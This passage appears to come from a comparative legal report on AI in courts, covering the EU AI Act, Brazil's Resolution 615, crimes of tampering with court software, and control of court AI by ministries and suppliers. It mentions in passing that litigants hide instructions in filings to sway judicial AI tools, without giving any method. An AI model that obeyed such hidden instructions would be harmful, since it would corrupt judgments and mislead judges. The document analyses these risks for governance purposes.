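The court must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for litigation, and a party who discovers an omission while preparing a further appeal may find that the court has already deleted the logs. On a sensible reading, a period that suits the system's purpose would last at least until the time for appeal has passed.

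Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the court will use the tool, whom it may harm, who will oversee it, and what the court will do if harm occurs. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court must also report the results to the supervisory authority on a template that the EU's AI Office will publish. Since the July amendments, courts may reuse relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment.

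Article 27 does not require the supervisor to approve the assessment, and a court that finds serious risks may still use the system unless another rule forbids it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the duty to carry out an assessment is only a minimum, so member states may demand stricter scrutiny of public bodies. The paper regards the duties on providers as fully harmonised, which would leave a national parliament freer to tighten the rules for its courts than for their suppliers.

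Under the EU AI Act, national authorities supervise the AI systems that courts use. The AI Office supervises many systems built by the developer of the underlying model, but the amended Article 75 excludes systems for the administration of justice. Under Article 74, each state designates its data protection authority or a similarly independent body to supervise these systems, and that body's work may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. This limit protects judicial independence, but it may be hard to investigate how a judge used a tool without examining how she decided.

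### Brazil's bans and risk classes

Article 10 of the CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615* (2025) bans systems whose results nobody can review or change, and the use of biometric patterns to recognise emotions. Courts may not use tools that rank people by behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. Nor may they use a tool's prediction of crime or reoffending, based on a person's traits or behaviour, as part of the reasons for a decision. A Brazilian judge who cited a score like the one in Eric Loomis's case would probably break this rule.

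An annex lists five high-risk uses, AR1 to AR5, and eight low-risk ones, BR1 to BR8. The court that develops or buys a tool classifies it. The table compares some of these classifications with the EU's.

| Tool | EU AI Act | Resolution 615 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes how the law applies to the facts | High-risk | High-risk (AR4) |
| Assesses evidence | High-risk | High-risk (AR2) |
| Writes up a decision on the judge's instructions | High-risk | Low-risk if the judge supervises and settles the final version (BR4) |
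| Summarises a file | High-risk if it selects the key arguments | Low-risk if a person supervises (BR1) |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the high-risk class | Low-risk if a person makes the final check (BR7) |
| Detects departures from a court's usual decisions | Exempt only under conditions | Low-risk if it does not replace human assessment (BR2) |

Human supervision affects a tool's risk classification in Brazil but not in the EU. The Brazilian approach gives courts a reason to build supervision into their tools and reserves the heaviest audits for the most dangerous uses. Its weakness is that the classification depends on how people use the tool after launch. If judges stop giving instructions and accept whatever a BR4 tool writes, the tool is doing high-risk work while still classified as low-risk. Article 11 requires courts to review low-risk tools periodically to confirm they remain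 so, but a court would have to observe its judges to know whether they were still supervising the tool.

### The judge, the supplier and the committee

Article 34 of Brazil's Resolution 615 requires AI systems used in courts to operate under human supervision and to let the competent judge change anything they produce. Under Article 32, judges and staff must be able to review the output in detail, along with the data and method behind it, and no system may restrict or replace their final authority. These articles explicitly mention judges and are closer to CEPEJ's five requirements than the AI Act is.

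Resolution 615 allows judges and staff to use generative AI, preferably through tools that their court provides and monitors. If the court offers no tool tailored to judicial work, they may subscribe to one privately, but they must take training and remain responsible for the result. The supplier may not use their data for any purpose, including training, without express authorisation. Users may not enter confidential documents unless these are anonymised or protected by technical safeguards. Judges must also report their use of the tool to the court.

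Courts that buy generative AI must write similar terms into the contract and may demand external security audits. The resolution bars private or external generative AI from high-risk uses. Suppliers must offer the option of not storing prompts, or of deleting them. Using this option protects confidential files but removes evidence an auditor might need, so the court would then have to keep its own record of the prompts.

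A judge may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record its use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

Article 27 of the resolution requires systems to use version control and audit records to prevent changes to data between its arrival and its use in development. Courts must keep a copy of the data behind each relevant version of a model, normally for at least a year after they replace that version. High-risk tools must keep logs, which should help identify "malicious or improper" use, a phrase broad enough to include use by insiders. The resolution has no specific clause on hidden instructions, which litigants have tried in Brazilian courts.

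The National Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Judiciary oversees the controls in Resolution 615. It has 14 full members. Those from the courts, judicial schools and the CNJ can vote, while lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can speak but not vote. The committee can reclassify a tool, order an impact assessment, set the audit method and restrict commercial products. When it finds a breach, it sets a deadline for correction. Its monitoring is expressly not disciplinary, so it has to refer misconduct to another body.

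The voting rule protects judicial independence but leaves the judiciary to supervise itself. However, if there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar association and prosecutors can see its impact assessment and petition the committee for an audit.

The resolution does not bind the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court, because the court ruled in 2005 (ADI 3367) that the CNJ has no authority over it. No clause in the resolution mentions this exclusion. The gap matters because the court has had its own AI drafting assistant, MARIA, since December 2024.

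### What changed from Resolution 332, and whether courts comply

Resolution 615 replaced Resolution 332 of 2020, which the CNJ had written mainly for case management tools. Resolution 332 already required courts to register AI models and preserve users' autonomy. Resolution 615 added the risk classes, the committee and the rules on generative AI. Resolution 332 discouraged AI in criminal cases in general terms, particularly for suggesting predictive decisions, while Resolution 615 bans specific uses and classes others as high-risk.

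Courts had until March 2026, 12 months after Resolution 615 was published, to adapt existing tools. There is much more evidence about how many judges use AI than about whether their courts follow the rules. Disclosure in the decision is optional, so the low rate of disclosure among judges does not show that they are breaking the rules. The share of AI-assisted decisions that courts register internally would be a proper measure of compliance.

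The Santa Catarina order with its AI instructions still attached came six months after the deadline, but it is one case in a very large court system. The committee must publish audit results in a yearly report, which could be much more informative.

### One appeals tool under both texts

Suppose an appeal court that receives 8,000 appeals a year wants to use a private company's product, built on a large language model. The product reads the lower court's judgment and the notice of appeal, writes a two-page summary and drafts a decision.

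The product is high-risk in the EU, but in Brazil its risk level depends on whether the judge decides the outcome first or the tool proposes it. If the judge types "dismiss, the appeal arrived late" and the tool writes this up, it is producing a supporting text on her instructions, which is low-risk. If she presses a button and the tool proposes to dismiss the appeal, it has applied the law to the facts, which is high-risk. The court may not use a private product for that, so it would have to develop its own tool or have the company remove the button.

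This gives Brazilian courts a reason to have judges form a view before they read a draft, a safeguard missing from CEPEJ's requirements. A judge can still type an outcome without reading anything, but the AI Act offers no similar incentive.

If the EU duties already applied, the work before launch would fall to these people:

- The company documents the system, builds in logs and oversight functions, tests and declares its accuracy, carries out its own conformity assessment and registers the product. No outside body has to certify a court tool.
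- The court checks the registration, appoints and trains overseers, informs its staff, assesses the impact on rights and notifies the supervisor.

In Brazil, the court does most of it:

- It classifies the tool, registers it in Sinapses (the judiciary's AI platform), trains the users and puts the required terms in the contract.
- For a high-risk tool of its own, it must register before development begins. It must also document the tool in plain language, set up logs where technically possible and publish the conclusions of an impact assessment. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors and public defenders should be able to follow that assessment where possible.

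In each appeal, the European court has to maintain oversight of the system, preserve the logs and tell any natural person whom the decision concerns that it used the system. The judge's duty to check the draft comes mainly from national law and judicial guidance. In Brazil, the resolution itself requires the judge to interpret, verify and revise the output, and the system records in its logs that the text was AI-assisted.

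Suppose an update makes the tool skip any ground of appeal that appears in an annex. A judge signs a draft that ignores a tenant's second ground, and the tenant's lawyer notices.

Under the AI Act, a court that has reason to think the tool presents a risk must stop using it and inform the provider and the supervisor without undue delay. If the error is a "serious incident", which includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the court must tell the provider immediately and then the supervisor. The provider must investigate and report, normally within 15 days. Under Article 86, the tenant may also be able to demand an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

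The Brazilian court must report the problem to the committee within 72 hours of identifying it, with a description, its causes and the corrective steps. That is enough time to notice that a ground is missing but may be too little to trace the fault to an update, so the first report will often have to give a provisional cause.

The tenant is unlikely to be the only victim. If the faulty version ran for three weeks, it handled about 460 appeals. When the ministry in England had a calculator fail, it found the affected cases and wrote to the parties. Neither Article 26 of the Act nor Article 42 of the resolution obliges the court to do the same. Reopening the decisions would depend on ordinary procedural law.

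### Duties that name no test

An inspector could easily check some of these duties, such as registration, the 72-hour report and the court's duty to keep logs for six months. The duties that matter most for control are much harder to check. The AI Act does not define "appropriate" accuracy or "necessary" competence, and a company might point to a warning about automation bias and a reject button as proof of effective oversight, even if judges miss most of the errors. In Brazil, three of the seven measures for high-risk tools, including logs, apply only "whenever technically possible", and the resolution does not specify who decides what is possible.

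Defenders of flexible wording have good arguments. The AI Act covers uses as different as face recognition and recruitment, and no single accuracy figure could suit them all. Even within one court, an error rate that is tolerable in a transcript may be unacceptable in a draft ruling. Precise rules also become outdated, as Resolution 332 did within five years. A fixed threshold would also encourage suppliers to design their systems just to meet it.

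They can add that the detail belongs in standards and guidance, which officials can update faster than a law. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on deployers' duties, and the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, already offers advice on Article 14. This argument is weak on timing, because late standards were a main reason for postponing the duties, and the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

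These answers justify leaving a pass mark out of the law, but not leaving out the duty to test. A legislature could require every court to measure how often its judges catch a tool's errors and to publish the result, without setting a required rate. Article 39 of the Brazilian resolution comes close, because it requires courts to publish both their intended and achieved results, but a court could meet that duty with figures on time saved.

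In the table, "supervisor" means the national market surveillance authority and "committee" the Brazilian one.

| Control | EU AI Act | Resolution 615 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk class | Article 6, Annex III | Articles 9–11, annex | EU: provider, then supervisor. Brazil: court, then committee |
| Logs | Articles 12 and 26(6) | Articles 13(V), 19 §6 and 21 §2 | EU: provider and court, then supervisor. Brazil: court, then auditors |
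| Human oversight | Articles 14 and 26(2) | Articles 19, 20 and 32–34 | EU: provider and court, then supervisor. Brazil: judge and court, then committee |
| Accuracy | Article 15(1)–(3) | Article 13(I) and (V) | EU: provider, then supervisor. Brazil: court, then auditors |
| Protection from tampering | Article 15(5) | Articles 27–29 and 31 | EU: provider, then supervisor. Brazil: court, then auditors |
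| Impact assessment | Article 27 | Article 14 | EU: court, which notifies supervisor. Brazil: court, with access for the bar, prosecutors and defenders |
| Registration | Articles 26(8) and 49 | Article 24 | EU: court, before use. Brazil: CNJ and committee |
| Generative AI from outside suppliers | Article 25 if the court changes its purpose | Articles 19 and 20 | EU: supervisor. Brazil: court and committee |
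| Notice to parties | Article 26(11) | Articles 19 §6 and 33 | EU: supervisor. Brazil: court; mention in the decision is optional |
| Error reports | Articles 26(5) and 73 | Article 42 | EU: supervisor. Brazil: committee |

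## Legal bans on interfering with court algorithms

The AI Act and Resolution 615 require companies and courts to protect their systems, but neither sets a punishment for anyone who attacks those systems. The punishments come from much older bans on influencing a judge, from general computer-crime law and, in Ukraine, from an offence written specifically for court software.

### General bans on influencing a court

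Most legal systems punish attempts to influence a court improperly, whatever the method. In England and Wales, the offence of perverting the course of justice covers any act that tends to pervert the course of justice and is intended to do so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Article 376 of Ukraine's Criminal Code, in an English text published by UNODC, the UN's crime office, covers "any interference with activity of a judge" that aims to obstruct the judge's work or obtain an unlawful judgment. The basic penalty in that version is a fine, up to two years' correctional labour or up to six months' arrest.

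Bans this broad can cover tampering with software. A litigant who hides an instruction in a filing to win an unlawful judgment is interfering with the judge's work, even if the judge sees only the software's summary. The wording fits less well when no judge takes part. If someone changes the builder's address so that the payment order never reaches him, only a court official and a program have handled the case, and a prosecutor would have to argue that their work was still "activity of a judge".

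Governments can also break the ban on interference. The CCJE cites *Sovtransavto Holding v. Ukraine* (2002) for the rule that courts must be independent of the executive. Ukraine's president had urged the head of the country's highest commercial court to defend Ukrainian interests in a dispute with a Russian company, and the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to a fair trial. A minister who ordered a change to a case-allocation program would similarly put the state in breach. The European Convention on Human Rights makes the state liable, so any penalty for the minister has to come from national criminal law.

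### Clauses that mention the software

Some procedural codes explicitly apply the ban to software. Article 18 of Ukraine's Code of Administrative Procedure imposes legal liability for unauthorised interference in the courts' information system "and in the automated distribution of cases between judges". Ukraine's 2010 law on the judiciary also barred the wishes of a judge or anyone else from influencing the distribution.

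Russia's Civil Procedure Code requires courts to choose the judge with an automated information system that takes account of workload and specialism. If they cannot use the system, they must use another method that excludes influence by people with an interest in the outcome. The explicit ban on influence thus applies to the fallback method, although allocation scandals in several countries have shown that software does not exclude influence by itself.

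China's 2022 opinions on judicial AI require courts to protect network and data security. To punish interference, prosecutors have to use Article 286 of the Criminal Law, which makes it a crime to delete or alter data in any kind of computer system if the consequences are serious. Kazakhstan's Criminal Code also has general offences of unlawfully accessing data (Article 205) and unlawfully destroying or modifying it (Article 206).

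Under the principles of Ukraine's High Anti-Corruption Court, as the Ukrainian Judiciary describes them, AI tools "should not interfere with the administration of justice". This restricts what the court may use AI for but does not address people who tamper with the AI.

### Ukraine's Article 376-1

Ukraine's parliament added Article 376-1 to the Criminal Code in 2009 to protect the courts' electronic document system. It later widened the article to cover automated systems in the courts, the High Council of Justice, the commission that assesses judges and the State Judicial Administration. Kapitonov (2024), in *Кримінальна відповідальність за незаконне втручання в роботу автоматизованої системи документообігу суду*, a doctoral thesis on the article, divides the offence into four acts:

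- deliberately entering false information, such as a wrong filing date or a different judge
- deliberately entering information late
- unauthorised actions with information in the system
- any other interference with the system's operation, such as deleting data, changing a password or launching a virus.

A clerk who holds back a claim for a day may change which judges are available when the program runs. But the rule against late entry is too vague for a criminal offence. Staff must register a document on the day it arrives, and Kapitonov points out that nobody has specified whether that day ends at 18:00 or at midnight.

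The person must act deliberately, so a typing mistake or a technical fault is not a crime. The motive does not matter, and the offence is complete as soon as the person commits the act. A prosecutor therefore does not have to prove that a rigged allocation led to a wrong judgment. Proving this would often be impossible because the proper judge might have decided the same way. The penalties can include imprisonment, and part 2 of the article increases them for people who act as a group by prior agreement.

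Only officials with the right to use the system and people who access it without authorisation can commit the offence. This leaves out people who have valid access but are not officials. Kapitonov expects this gap to grow as the courts' system exchanges data with the police, the bar association and other bodies, because many of their users have lawful access without being officials. By the same reasoning, the article would not cover a supplier's programmer with a valid maintenance account, or a litigant who submits a hidden instruction through his own account, though Article 376 might apply to the litigant.

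A draft of a new Ukrainian criminal code would define the offence by its aim, covering anyone who interferes with the system to unlawfully influence the allocation of criminal cases, the selection of jurors, information about the progress of a case, the registration of correspondence, or participation by video. This would close the gap for users who are not officials. But prosecutors would have to prove the aim, and the fixed list would quickly become outdated. For example, it would not cover someone who altered a program that summarises evidence.

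The current article avoids that problem by listing "other interference" as a fourth banned act. Another Ukrainian scholar, Osadchyi, objects that this phrase already includes the other three acts, so parliament could have banned all illegal interference in one sentence. Kapitonov accepts that the phrase lets the law cover new methods, but warns that it is vague enough that courts could convict people wrongly or let guilty people escape.

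### Whether reading counts as interference

In 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau named several Kyiv lawyers as suspects under part 2 over alleged illegal access to closed court decisions, in a case known for its use of a "bot". UNN's *Much ado about nothing, but is there a crime* reports that another lawyer, Yuriy Sukhov, thinks they probably committed no crime. He argues that interference means changing, destroying or blocking data, so only reading or copying a decision does not count.

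Sukhov's reading fits the word "interference", but it fits less well with the ban on "unauthorised actions with information", which does not require changing the data. Kapitonov also lists leaks among the possible consequences of the offence. However, Article 362 of the same code covers unauthorised copying separately, which suggests that parliament mentions copying when it wants to punish it.

Parliament has considered clearer legal wording for state databases in general. A bill that passed its first reading in January 2024 would explicitly add public electronic registers to the general computer-crime article, according to the Centre of Policy and Legal Reform's *Unauthorized Interference in the Public Electronic Registers Operation* (2025). UNN's *The Parliament supported the establishment of criminal liability for unauthorized copying* reports that the bill would also punish people who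 sell or spread the data.

### How often Ukraine enforces the article

The main figures come from the Prosecutor General's Office, as reported in *Основи методики розслідування незаконного втручання в роботу автоматизованих систем* (Moisieiev, 2026), a thesis on investigating these offences.

| Year | Proceedings opened | Sent to court |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | 0 |
| 2021 | 32 | 2 |
| 2022 | 46 | 0 |
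| 2023 | 65 | 19 |
| 2024 | 42 | 9 |
| 2025 | 35 | 3 |
| 2026 (January to April) | 17 | 1 |

That is 34 out of 267, or about 13%. Moisieiev gives 9.7% because he averages the yearly percentages. Convictions are even rarer. Kapitonov found only five applications of the article in the national register of court decisions. The High Anti-Corruption Court (VAKS, 2026) lists one person under the article among those it convicted or acquitted between September 2019 and June 2026.

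Kapitonov describes a case in which the head of staff at a district court in the Khmelnytskyi region registered two requests from an investigator in December 2015. Two days later she overwrote the entries with details from a different investigation, so the existing case numbers belonged to other requests. She was authorised to use the system, but the court held her criminally liable for unauthorised actions with the information in it.

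Moisieiev describes a case from Dnipro in which a court employee could register only administrative offences. A man trying to recover a debt of 50,000 hryvnias asked him for help, and the employee wanted 25,000 to influence the decision. The employee then went into a part of the system he had no authority to use and marked the other judges as unavailable, so that the claim went to a particular judge. Investigators found 20,000 hryvnias in his office. The charges combined Article 376-1 with trading in influence, and the bribe probably made the tampering much easier to prove.

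Kapitonov blames the small number of cases on the article's wording, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the number sent to court fell from 19 in 2023 to three in 2025 while the wording stayed the same. Moisieiev says the offence is hard to prove because offenders often use a valid account or a colleague's login, delete log entries and pass the change off as a technical fault. A suspect can also deny that he was the one at the keyboard. Prosecutors charge junior staff more often than senior officials, whose involvement is harder to prove because, for example, a court president can give an oral instruction without logging in.

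### General computer crime

Most countries have no offence like Article 376-1 and rely on general computer-crime law. The main international model is the Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty that many countries outside Europe have also joined. Four of its offences matter most for courts:

- illegal access (Article 2): entering all or part of a computer system without right
- data interference (Article 4): damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data without right
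- system interference (Article 5): seriously hindering a system by such means, or by feeding data into it
- computer-related forgery (Article 7): making data inauthentic so that others will rely on it as genuine for legal purposes.

All four offences require intent. Article 2 covers someone who gets into a system and only reads data, although countries may add conditions, such as that the person broke through a security measure. The Council of Europe lists Article 361, Ukraine's general computer-crime provision, as the counterpart to Article 2. The forgery offence fits a swapped judgment or a backdated filing well, but fits a hidden instruction badly because the document does come from the party who filed it.

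The phrase "without right" makes these offences hard to apply to insiders. A police officer in Georgia took money to look up a number plate in an official database. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal ban on exceeding authorised access, because his password entitled him to search that database, even though his purpose was improper. A court clerk who used her own login to read a file for a litigant could rely on the same reasoning, though she might still be guilty of bribery. If she altered the file, prosecutors could use a separate part of the same law, which covers intentional damage to data.

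### The 2025 breach of the US federal courts

In August 2025 the US federal judiciary disclosed a series of sophisticated cyberattacks on its electronic filing and case management system, CM/ECF. Most of its documents are public, so the danger was that intruders could read the sealed ones, which include search warrants, unannounced indictments, and papers that identify people who cooperate with the police. According to press reports, the intruders might have learned the names of confidential informants, and investigators had found evidence of Russian involvement.

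Exposure of this kind can do serious harm even if no records are changed. A suspect who reads a sealed warrant can destroy evidence, and an informant may be in physical danger. Several courts responded by taking sealed filings off the system and accepting them on paper or on separate drives.

There is much less evidence that the intruders altered anything. Politico reported an anonymous claim that they had tampered with about a dozen dockets (the official lists of events in a case) in one district. In its statement that month, the judiciary discussed confidential documents but did not mention altered ones.

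A false docket entry might be discovered because the parties keep copies of what they filed and received. Changes to the docket software's settings would be harder to notice. In many districts the same software also assigns judges at random, and the parties have no copy of the draw.

This was clearly illegal access under US law and the Budapest Convention. But a criminal ban has little effect on a foreign intelligence service whose government will not extradite its officers, so courts depend on technical protection against such attackers.

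### France's ban on profiling judges

Someone can also put pressure on a court by studying its published decisions, without tampering with its software. Article 33 of France's justice reform law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and registry staff to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Violations carry the same penalties as data protection offences, up to five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

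The ban came with a plan to publish court decisions in bulk. Lawmakers feared that companies would use the decisions to sell profiles of individual judges. A litigant with money could then look for the court most likely to favour him, and a judge labelled "lenient" in a public ranking might change how she ruled. The Constitutional Council accepted this reasoning when it upheld the ban, citing pressure on judges and strategies for choosing a court that could distort the working of justice.

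Critics reply that judges exercise public power and that the public is entitled to compare them. In 2016 the French lawyer Michaël Benesty published figures showing large differences in how often individual judges rejected appeals against deportation orders. If the outcome of such an appeal depends on the judge, the person facing deportation has a strong interest in knowing that. The Harris County bail study modelled each magistrate separately. A French researcher who used judges' names to group decisions in that way could be committing a crime.

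The ban also favours large law firms, which can still learn about local judges from their own cases and their lawyers' memories, while a defendant without a lawyer has no substitute for published analysis. It does not clearly stop a ministry or court president from analysing judges with internal data, since it targets the reuse of published information.

A narrower law could forbid the sale of predictions about how a named judge will decide a pending case, but allow research on past decisions with safeguards for judges' privacy. *Основні принципи відповідального використання ШІ у системі правосуддя* (Bernaziuk, 2025) describes a similar restriction in draft rules for the staff of Ukraine's Supreme Court, which would forbid staff to use AI to predict individual judges' decisions in specific cases. The rules would not bind law firms or companies, the main targets of the French law.

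### Who breaks which rule

The widest gap in these bans concerns suppliers. If the contract for the appeals tool allowed updates, the company had a right to make the update that caused the tool to skip grounds of appeal in annexes. The company entered no false data and did not intend to favour anyone. If the contract also did not require it to give notice of updates, it may not have broken any ban on interference, even though such an update can affect far more cases than a clerk who takes a bribe.

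The table combines rules from several legal systems, so no single country necessarily has all of them.

| Who | Act | Rule broken | Possible sanction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigant | Hides an instruction in a filing | Ban on influencing a court; duty to litigate in good faith | Fine; prosecution in serious cases | Computer-crime law fits badly, because he may lawfully file documents |
| Intruder | Reads sealed files | Illegal access | Prison or fine | Article 376-1 may not cover reading; foreign attackers are out of reach |
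| Intruder | Alters a docket or swaps a judgment | Data interference; forgery; Article 376-1 | Prison or fine | The court needs a reliable original to prove the change |
| Court employee | Marks judges as absent to steer a case | Article 376-1; bribery if someone pays | Prison, fine or dismissal | A shared login can hide who did it |
| Court employee | Reads a file for a litigant with her own password | Confidentiality rules; bribery if someone pays | Dismissal; prosecution | US law on unauthorised access does not apply after *Van Buren* |
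| Supplier | Secretly changes results to favour a client | Data interference; ban on influencing a court | Prison or fine; loss of the contract | Article 376-1 does not cover a non-official with valid access |
| Supplier | Makes an update that the contract allows and does not tell the court | Possibly none | Damages if the contract requires notice | No offence applies, even if many results change |
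| Analytics company | Ranks named judges | French law of 2019 | Up to five years in prison and €300,000 | The state's own analysis of judges is not clearly covered |
| Minister | Has technicians adjust the allocation program | Right to an independent court; abuse of office | Judgment against the state; prosecution | An oral order is hard to prove, and a minister may be able to change the rules lawfully |

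## Control by ministries, court administrations and suppliers

Ministries and suppliers can influence court decisions without breaking any of these bans. In many countries, a justice ministry or a company working for it chooses a model's training data, sets its defaults and decides when to install a new version. The people who make these choices never see a case file, and most act lawfully and do not want to favour anyone, but each choice can affect thousands of cases.

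### Five ways to shape results from outside the courtroom

Training data can favour a party that decides which disputes reach a judge. Suppose a welfare ministry faces 1,000 benefit claims a year. It concedes the 300 strongest, and claimants win 200 of the 700 that judges decide. A model trained on the judgments would put claimants' success rate at 29%, although they were in the right in half of the disputes. The 29% figure is accurate for the cases that come to court as long as the ministry keeps conceding strong claims. If it starts to contest every claim, the strong ones will come to court too, and the model will underestimate their chances.

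Training data can also favour one legal tradition, which matters for the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) because it hears cases from 27 countries. Its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* (2026), adopted in January, warns that over-reliance on AI may reduce attention to other legal systems and let certain legal cultures dominate.

Default settings make one decision quicker to enter than the others. In a template for detention hearings, an administrator could preselect "extend detention" and fill in standard reasons. A judge with thirty hearings on her list could still order release, but she would have to write the reasons herself, which takes longer.

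The order of search results matters because a busy judge may not read past the first page. Suppose a database holds 40 decisions on late complaints about defective goods, and buyers won 25 of them. The supplier ranks decisions by how often later courts cited them, and the most cited ones are older and stricter towards buyers. The first ten results could then include eight wins for sellers, all of them genuine and relevant.

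Access rights determine who can read a judge's work before she has finished it. A support technician with remote access can often open everything on her computer except files protected by a separate password. If the technician works for a ministry that is the defendant in her case, the ministry could learn how the judge is inclined to rule while it still has time to settle.

The timing of an update can produce different results in cases that should be treated alike. If an administration installs a new version of a risk tool on a Wednesday, two men arrested for the same burglary may get different scores because one had his hearing on Tuesday. A ministry could also exploit the timing. If it knew that a summary tool skipped annexes, it could delay the fix until judges had decided a batch of claims against the state.

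The CCJE warned that if judges come to depend on such tools, decision-making passes to "those who design the data tools". It considered this danger acute when states outsource the design, because a few companies tend to control AI.

EU law requires the rules on courts to dispel reasonable doubt about whether outside factors can affect judges, so the possibility of influence can be a problem even if nobody acts on it. In *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence*, Gentile applies this standard to software. She argues that government influence over data centres, training data or algorithm design would raise such doubt, and that a government should therefore not provide a court's AI. She also worries about foreign providers, because another state could use them for surveillance.

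### The dispute over Hesse's court network

German judges made a similar argument in court, although their case concerned an ordinary computer network. A federal and state working group, the Arbeitsgruppe Zukunft der BLK, had already accepted in *Welches Maß an IT-Zentralisierung verträgt die Dritte Gewalt* (2009) that heavy use of IT can affect judicial independence.

In the state of Hesse, the judges' network was run by the central data-processing office, part of the state's finance administration, whose tax offices regularly appear in court as parties. A group of judges complained to the special court that hears disputes about judges' service, arguing that the courts themselves had to run the network and that leaving it to an outside authority violated their independence under the German constitution.

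Hesse's appeal court for such disputes ruled in April 2010. Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Entwurf eines IT-Gesetzes für die Justiz des Landes Schleswig-Holstein* (2015), a bill from another German state with the same problem, summarises the outcome. The court held that outside administration did not in itself violate judicial independence, but allowed it only on two conditions:

- Binding rules must govern the handling of documents from the judges' decision-making.
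- The justice minister must check compliance together with elected representatives of the judges, who have an equal say.

The Federal Court of Justice upheld the ruling on 6 October 2011 (RiZ(R) 7/10), and the Federal Constitutional Court left it in place in January 2013.

The judges lost their main claim, and the data centre kept the network. But the second condition gave them an equal part in checking the people who run their computers, which few judges elsewhere have. In December 2011 Hesse passed a law that created a separate IT office for the justice system and gave the justice side professional supervision of the data centre's work for the courts. The law also set up a control commission of elected judges, prosecutors and *Rechtspfleger* (senior court officers who decide some matters themselves).

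Schleswig-Holstein uses Dataport, a public IT provider that six German states share. The state government concluded that an internal decree would not satisfy the Hesse ruling, so it proposed a statute. The bill required the courts' systems to be technically separate from those of the rest of the administration. It barred administrators from reading judges' documents and from passing on those documents, metadata or usage logs. Dataport would have to log every access and report it to the justice ministry at once, and the ministry would have to tell a judge if someone had opened a document traceable to her. A commission of five judges, one prosecutor and one *Rechtspfleger* would monitor compliance.

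The ban on sharing logs suits AI tools particularly well, because a record of a judge's prompts and rejected drafts can reveal more about her thinking than the finished judgment does. But the bill made an exception for the executive's official supervision of judges. Supervisors could still obtain documents and logs under existing law, though in pending cases only if this was indispensable.

A larger gap is that the German rules mainly stop outsiders from reading judges' documents. An administrator can change a search ranking or delay an update without opening any of them. He could meet both Hesse conditions and still affect the results of cases.

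Süptitz and Eymann, of the University of Bayreuth, noted that a German federal plan to concentrate government IT with a few providers could also cover federal courts, including the Federal Constitutional Court.

### Judges in procurement and public control of infrastructure

The CCJE would involve judges earlier than the German rulings do. Its opinion calls for them to take part in the "purchase, design and control of technology", through a judicial council or otherwise. It also calls for them to agree to the technology's introduction, which, taken literally, gives them a veto. The CCJE considers judges' involvement particularly important where a justice ministry runs the courts, alone or jointly with the judiciary.

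A judge who cannot follow the technical part of a tender can contribute little to the purchasing committee. Schleswig-Holstein's bill addressed this by giving commission members up to twenty working days of paid leave per term for training. Elected representatives protect judges' internal independence better than a court president does, because a president might welcome a tool the judges would not want, such as one that shows which of them reject its drafts.

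The CCJE also wants any body that supervises data protection in judicial work to be part of the judiciary, because it regards oversight by the executive or a national regulator as a threat to judicial independence. The EU AI Act instead provides for a supervisor outside the judiciary.

CEPEJ's guidelines concentrate on contracts and infrastructure. They warn that judges who use unofficial chatbots may send case data to foreign data centres, mainly in the United States, where the company can use it to retrain its models. Courts should therefore use commercial AI only under a formal contract between a public authority and the supplier. Besides the liability clause described earlier, the contract should:

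- forbid unauthorised transfers of data to third parties
- require the supplier to destroy data after a fixed period
- ban the use of court data for retraining without express permission
- provide for security audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system
- set out how the supplier reports incidents.

CEPEJ treats control of the infrastructure as essential. It says open-source models should run on public servers under the exclusive control of judicial authorities "or governmental entities", while commercial models can run in collaboration with the supplier. Allowing control by governmental entities limits how much this protects judicial independence. If a justice ministry hosts the model, a foreign company can no longer read the files or change the software, but the ministry holds all five of the powers described above. Courts in that position need the judges'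 veto as well as the contract terms.

### Who approves a tool

New York's court system chooses and controls its own tools through its Division of Technology and Court Research, so the state's executive has no direct say. The division applies a policy that came from an advisory committee of judges, administrators, lawyers and academics, who serve alongside their regular jobs. Williams considers such a committee suited to writing guidance but not to producing evidence, and the division's safety approval does not supply that evidence.

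In England and Wales, the senior judiciary sets the conditions products must meet. HM Courts & Tribunals Service provides much of the technology. It is an agency of the Ministry of Justice, and ministers and senior judges oversee it jointly. CEPEJ cites the rollout of Microsoft Copilot to judges in April 2025 as an example of public bodies using such tools with guarantees that the supplier will not retrain its models on their data.

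France relies more on its justice ministry. Meneceur (2025) reports in *La transformation numérique de la justice* that the ministry began setting up an AI programme directorate and a high-level observatory after it received a report on AI in May 2025. The Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, is also adopting AI itself. If official approval takes too long, more judges and staff may secretly use commercial products, which neither the ministry nor the judiciary controls.

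The EU Court of Justice has an Artificial Intelligence Management Board, made up of members of its two courts and representatives of its administration. The board can propose changes to the charter and detailed guidance, but the charter does not specify who approves individual tools. The Court has also promised to comply with the AI Act, as far as practically possible, before the Act's duties apply.

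| System | Who controls the tools | Judges' part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | The court system's technology division | Some sit on the advisory committee | Approval does not cover suitability |
| England and Wales | The judiciary sets conditions; a shared agency provides technology | Senior judges lead on policy | Responsibility for a bad choice may be unclear |
| France | The justice ministry, with separate work at the Cour de cassation | Volunteers test the state chatbot | The executive leads, and staff use other tools covertly |
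| EU Court of Justice | The Court itself | Members of both courts sit on the board | The charter names no approver |

The arrangements in New York and at the EU Court offer the best protection against governments. Neither removes the risk from inside the institution, since a court's own administrators may choose a tool that a judge dislikes.

### When a supplier changes the model

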